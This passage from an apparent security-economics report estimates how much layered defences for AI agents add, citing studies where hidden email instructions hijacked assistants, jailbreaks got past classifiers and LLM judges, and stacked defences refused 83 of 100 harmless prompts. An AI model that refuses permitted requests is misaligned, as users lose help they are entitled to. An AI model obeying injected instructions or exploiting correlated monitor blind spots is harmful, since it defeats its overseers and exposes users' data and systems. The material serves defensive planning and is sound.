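In the example, a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%. The classifier's added protection falls from 9 percentage points to 4.5.

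Some correlation is likely because the classifier is often a language model too, and an instruction that reads like ordinary business email may get past both. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the effect on 560 agent actions that a safety layer should block, such as deleting a production database. A set of 174 fixed rules missed 13.4% of them, and a language model acting as a judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts. But two judges that each missed 10.5% together missed 5.2%, when independence predicts 1.1%, which is a correlation of about 0.43. Using a judge from a different company didn't make the misses independent.

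A company that already has one such judge may therefore gain more from a crude rule set than from a second judge. A layer's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to how much it adds. Yang added rules for cloud services, which cut the rule set's own misses by 20% but caught nothing that a group of three other judges had all missed.

However, these results probably overstate how well fixed rules work, because all the actions came from the project that wrote the rules and no attacker adapted to them. On actions from another team, the rules' failures were partly correlated with the judges'. Even a layer that fails independently adds little if it misses too many harmful actions, and the rules missed 52.9% of them in a cloud-administration set they weren't written for.

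Correlation can also help the defender. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which people emailed hidden instructions to a simulated assistant. In the main phase, detectors flagged about half of the emails that reached the assistant. About 19% of the flagged emails got it to call its email tool, compared with 4% of the others. Blunt orders tend to work on the model but also set off the detector, while well-disguised ones often fail to make the model act. Overall, the detectors flagged 83% of the emails that triggered the tool, but this figure is rough because the totals pool 40 combinations of task, model and defence, including some with no detector.

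### Tests of layers alone and together

The direct way to measure how much protection a layer adds is to attack the whole system, then remove that layer and attack again. Few studies do this. Yang found only one earlier study that measured how failures overlap within a set of AI defences.

*LlamaFirewall* (2025), which describes a set of defences from Meta, gives enough figures to calculate what each of two layers adds. The first, PromptGuard, is a small classifier that looks for suspicious text. The second, AlignmentCheck, is a language model that compares an agent's actions with the user's goal.

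| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

On its own, PromptGuard lowers the success rate by 10.1 percentage points. With AlignmentCheck already in place, it lowers the rate by 1.1 points, about a ninth as much. If the two failed independently, the combined rate would have been about 1.2% instead of 1.75%. Most of PromptGuard's value disappears simply because AlignmentCheck has already stopped the same attacks, and correlated failures take away a little more. (The test replayed recorded sessions with a single type of attack, so no attacker adapted here either.)

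Alotaibi and Ahmed used adaptive attackers to test seven jailbreak defences on small, older open models. On the main model tested, a guard model that classifies prompts and answers cut attack success from 74% to 3%, while the other six defences made little or no difference. They then attacked those six in combination. Based on the requests where all six had failed separately, the expected attack success rate was 47%, but the actual rate was 57%. Separate tests therefore overestimated the combined protection, even after allowing for overlap in what the defences missed. The guard model's result also depended on the type of attack, and 19% of attacks got past it when a language model rewrote the prompts.

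A model-level control may add no protection beyond what fixed rules provide. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an output filter stopped every leak of planted secrets in 15,000 attacks. Combined defences that relied on the model, without the filter, still leaked, though less seriously. Because the filter alone stopped every leak, adding these defences to it could not have prevented any more in that test. The filter would probably do worse with a paraphrased client file, as a data-loss filter would.

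In the email contest, combining every defence worked much better than using the best one alone. When the goal was to steal a profit forecast from another email and the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini, 32% of the teams that tried beat the best single defence and 17% beat all the defences combined. In a second phase, no team beat the combined defences on that model, but the organisers had changed several defences at once and couldn't tell which change mattered.

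*Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports one result in the form the formula needs. The last layer of its defense, a check on the model's answers, stopped about 60% of the attacks that had passed the two layers before it. Its content filter cut the success of simple attacks by 78% but of sophisticated ones by only 42%, so the filter's value depends on how sophisticated the attacks are.

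Results also depend on the software around the model. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) reports that one model refused a malicious add-on every time in one agent program, but the same attack succeeded 90% and 95% of the time in two others. The researchers chose that case because it showed the largest difference. Results also vary by model. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had a failure rate of 0.93% in browsing tests without added classifiers, compared with 3.7% for Opus 5, so classifiers on Sonnet 5 would have had less to prevent.

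None of these studies includes a login system, a firewall or an endpoint monitor. A company can take rough estimates for the model-level terms from them, but it has to make its own estimates of what its conventional controls do.

### Repeated attempts

A 1% success rate sounds low, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

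Cutting the rate to 0.1% lowers that to about 10%, but an attacker who can afford 1,000 tries is back at 63%.

The company should use the chance of at least one success if the first success causes the whole loss, as with a theft of weights. If each success adds to the loss, as with fraudulent payments, it should multiply the number of attempts by the chance that each one succeeds, as in the worked example.

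Real attempts are seldom independent. Attackers learn from failures. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* reports that one defence leaked in 0.4% of attacks over 25 rounds but 3.8% over 277. Attackers also differ in skill. In the email contest, teams that beat the language-model judge needed an average of 506 tries, while those that beat the text classifier needed 89. If every try had the same independent chance of success, the standard deviation would have been about as large as the average. The reported standard deviation for the classifier was 426, so some teams must have succeeded almost at once while others took far longer.

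Khlaaf raises a more basic objection to this kind of calculation. Engineers can multiply the failure rates of hardware parts because parts often wear out at random. Software fails systematically, which means that the same conditions produce the same failure until somebody changes the design. A classifier that misses 1% of test attacks may miss one particular text nearly every time, so an attacker who finds that text has much better odds than 1 in 100. This is a good reason not to treat the expected loss as a forecast, but the calculation can still help a company compare two controls if it tries pessimistic values and checks whether the ranking changes.

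### What the control costs

In the worked example, employees send the assistant 500,000 requests a year and the classifier wrongly stops 0.5% of them, or 2,500. At $8 of lost time each, these cost $20,000. An analyst who spends half the year on alerts costs $60,000, and the licence costs $20,000.

The classifier's total cost of $100,000 is less than the $160,000 it saves when conventional controls are weak, but more than the $80,000 it saves when they are strong. With strong controls, the classifier can therefore offer the largest remaining gain and still not be worth buying. If injection attempts triple, it again saves more than it costs.

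Simple classifiers add little delay. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that the two it timed added 23 and 45 milliseconds, when an average answer took 3.2 seconds. Together, they add 68 milliseconds per request, or about nine hours over 500,000 requests. A language model that reviews every action, such as AlignmentCheck, takes much longer.

Wrongful refusals can cost far more, and they are hard to predict from testing each defence separately. Alotaibi and Ahmed's main model refused 8 of 100 harmless prompts without any defences and 83 with all seven, including 23 that no single defence had refused. Few companies would run such a strict combination, but the defences in a milder one can still interact in ways that only a test of the whole system will show. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that scores models on refusing harmful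 requests while answering harmless ones. The index can help a company choose between models, but the company has to measure refusals on its own requests to estimate their cost.

An accuracy figure can also depend on staff time. One of Yang's judges missed 1.4% of harmful actions if a referral to a person counted as a stop, and 9.8% if it didn't. A company with nobody to handle the referrals should use the higher figure.

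### Four deployments

If a shop's public chatbot answers questions from published product pages and has no tools, someone who manipulates it can't reach anything else, and a rule about actions has nothing to restrict. Quotas limit the bills that heavy users can run up, and good key management protects the shop's account with the model provider. A content classifier is the most direct defence against jailbreaks, but an embarrassing answer usually does the shop little harm, while each wrongful refusal may lose a sale. The shop should probably try a different model or setting before paying for a classifier. Help Net Security reports that in Cisco's tests, turning on reasoning roughly halved the 88% success rate of long attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast. The estimate is very different for a general chatbot that might help someone make a weapon, because one successful attack could be so harmful that a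 classifier is worth many wrongful refusals.

A successful attack on a coding agent with credentials for live servers causes a large loss, and the agent reads web pages, software packages and bug reports that strangers can alter. The cheapest improvement is to limit what a hijacked agent can do by giving it short-lived keys to a test system and letting it connect only to approved addresses, which leaves little for a classifier to protect. If the agent has to change live systems, commands it is allowed to run can still do serious damage. The remaining loss may then justify both fixed rules and a language model that reviews each action, since Yang found less overlap between those two than between two language models. The rules have to cover the company's own cloud services, or they may miss as much as Yang's did.

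For a model downloaded from a public repository, checking the file format, scripts and template takes a few hours and removes most of the risk from malicious files. A backdoor scan is harder to value because nobody knows how common backdoors are. The company can instead work out how likely a backdoor would have to be for the scan to pay. Suppose a scan costs $5,000 in staff time and finds 80% of backdoors, and an attacker who used one would cause a loss of $500,000:

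$5,000 ÷ (0.8 × $500,000) = 1.25%

The scan is worth its cost if there is more than a 1.25% chance that the model has a backdoor that someone will use. That probability seems high for a model from an established developer, but perhaps not for a fine-tuned copy from an unknown account. Self-hosting affects the other paths too, because a hosting provider's classifiers don't come with the downloaded weights. A company whose self-hosted model reads strangers' documents may therefore get more from an input classifier than a customer whose provider already runs one.

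A developer guarding valuable weights can lose everything in one theft, so it should measure its risk as the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. With 20 serious attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success, that risk is about 18% a year. Cutting each attempt's chance to 0.1% lowers the yearly risk to about 2%. Tighter access, a second person's approval and caps on outbound traffic can help. An injection classifier on the public product can't, because a thief who breaks into the storage system never sends the model a prompt. The developer may still want classifiers to slow down customers who copy the model through its answers. It also has to check what its own agents can reach. If one of them can read the stored weights, a hidden instruction in a web page could start a theft. Removing that access would protect the weights better than a classifier that has to recognise the instruction.
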